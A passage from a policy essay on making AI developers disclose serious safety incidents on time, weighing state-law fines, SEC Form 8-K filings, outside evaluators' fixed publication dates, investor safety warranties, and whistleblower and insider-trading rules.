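DeVito and colleagues could measure compliance because the registry shows when each trial ended. The reporting deadline for an AI incident runs from an event that only the developer sees, so outsiders couldn't measure compliance the same way. Even a regulator would see only the incidents that developers chose to report, unless it had the power to inspect their records.

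The fines in the state laws are also small compared with what a company can gain by staying silent. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer that sold $40 billion of shares at an inflated valuation gained $7.4 billion for its existing shareholders, about 2,500 times the larger fine. The risk of a fraud suit or of losing customers would probably give such a company a stronger reason to report on time than the fine would.

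### Reporting incidents on Form 8-K

Allmendinger and colleagues mention other researchers' proposal that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K. Such a filing would reach investors and the public at the same time, unlike a report to a state agency. If the developer in the example were listed and decided on 1 March that the incident was material, it would have to file by Friday, 5 March.

The proposal would not help with private funding rounds, because private companies don't normally file this form. It would apply to Anthropic now that its shares are listed, but not to OpenAI while it remains private. It also wouldn't cover harms that are serious for the public but immaterial to investors, unless the SEC adopted something closer to double materiality.

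The existing rule on cyberattacks shows how an AI version might work. A company must decide whether an attack was material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, which limits how long it can delay the filing deadline by putting off that decision. It can leave out technical details that would interfere with its response. After the rule took effect in December 2023, some companies filed before deciding whether an attack was material because the trigger for filing was vague. In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies to use a different section of the form for these notices so that investors wouldn't mistake them for news of material attacks.

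Regulators could instead require more warnings about AI in risk factors, but these might soon become less informative, as cybersecurity warnings did after the SEC's 2011 guidance.

A simple example shows why this happens. Suppose 10 percent of companies have weak defenses. If 60 percent of these companies publish a warning, compared with 20 percent of the others, the chance that a company with a warning has weak defenses is:

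(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25 percent

If official guidance leads 95 percent of both groups to publish the warning, the chance falls back to 10 percent, and the warning carries no information. A dated report of an actual incident is less likely to become uninformative this way, because a company with no incident has nothing to file.

### Outside evaluators with their own timetable

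METR's contract to assess Anthropic showed that an outside evaluator can publish its conclusions shortly before an IPO. This could become a general rule, but that is untested. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found accountability measures in all 12 policies it examined, but a promise of outside oversight doesn't set a date for publishing the results.

An evaluator that can choose any date may also feel pressure to choose one that suits the developer, especially if it needs the developer's permission to study the next model. It would be safer for the two sides to fix the publication date when they sign the contract, before either knows the results.

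Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in other companies' software, works in a similar way. It gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the fix is ready. By 2019, more than 95 percent of the flaws it had reported had been fixed before the deadline. The team later began waiting another 30 days to publish the details of flaws fixed on time, so that users could install the fix first.

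An AI evaluator could do the same, but some weaknesses in AI models can't be fixed quickly. In those cases, it could publish its conclusion on the agreed date and withhold the method. Redactions are harder to resolve. All three states let developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why. A developer that controls the redactions can publish on time and still remove the most damaging evidence, so an evaluator needs the right to disclose that its conclusions depend on material the public can't see.

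### Safety warranties

Investors could write a disclosure deadline into their contracts by requiring a safety warranty. The developer would formally assure them, at signing and again at closing, that it had told them about every serious incident it knew of. This too is untested. The published terms of the SoftBank and Amazon investments in OpenAI contain no such warranty, though investors may have negotiated one privately.

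A warranty could also specify what happens if the assurance is false. In the earlier example, investors who didn't know about a flaw received 7.4 percent of the company instead of 9.1 percent. If the contract entitled them to the missing 1.7 percent, worth about $7.4 billion, the existing shareholders would lose all they had gained from the silence. A warranty would give investors a specific statement to sue over, which the *Macquarie* ruling requires for a claim based on a half-truth.

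If the warranty covered only incidents that the developer knew about, the developer would have a reason not to look for others. If it also covered unknown flaws, the developer would be insuring investors against problems that nobody could have found, and would probably ask for a higher price. As a compromise, the warranty could specify the tests that the developer must complete before closing.

The largest drawback is that the public might still learn nothing, because the developer could tell its investors about the incident in confidence and adjust the price. To prevent this, the contract could make publication a condition of closing, so that the developer had to disclose the incident publicly before it received the money. But investors might waive this condition, since publication could lower the value of the shares they were about to buy.

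### Whistleblowers and insiders' share sales

Employees who can report dangers can make it riskier for a company to stay silent, even if no disclosure deadline applies. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. New York's law has no such protection, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California and Illinois also both require an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although the firm describes these requirements as going further than California's law.

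Both laws protect only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered a failed safeguard would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The laws cover reports to government officials or people inside the company, but not to journalists or investors. It is also unclear how much they would help former employees, whom OpenAI could once exclude from its tender offers. Senator Chuck Grassley's 2025 federal bill would protect former employees.

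Another untested option is to ban executives and employees from selling shares while a serious incident at the company remains undisclosed. The law already forbids them from selling if they know about material bad news, but it can be hard to prove who knew. Equifax, a credit reporting company, discovered a huge data breach in July 2017 and announced it 40 days later. In between, an executive who had worked out that there was a breach sold nearly $1 million of shares, and he later went to prison for insider trading. In 2018, the SEC advised listed companies to consider restricting trading by insiders while they investigate a serious cyberattack.

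A ban on selling shares while a serious incident remains undisclosed would give everyone who wanted to sell a reason to push for early disclosure. It would also give them a reason not to record a problem as an incident, so someone with no shares to sell should make that decision. If the company suddenly canceled a tender offer, buyers could also infer that it had found a problem before it had worked out what the problem was. A developer could reduce this risk by letting staff sell only in short scheduled windows, as many listed companies do, and opening each window only after it had disclosed every serious incident it knew about.
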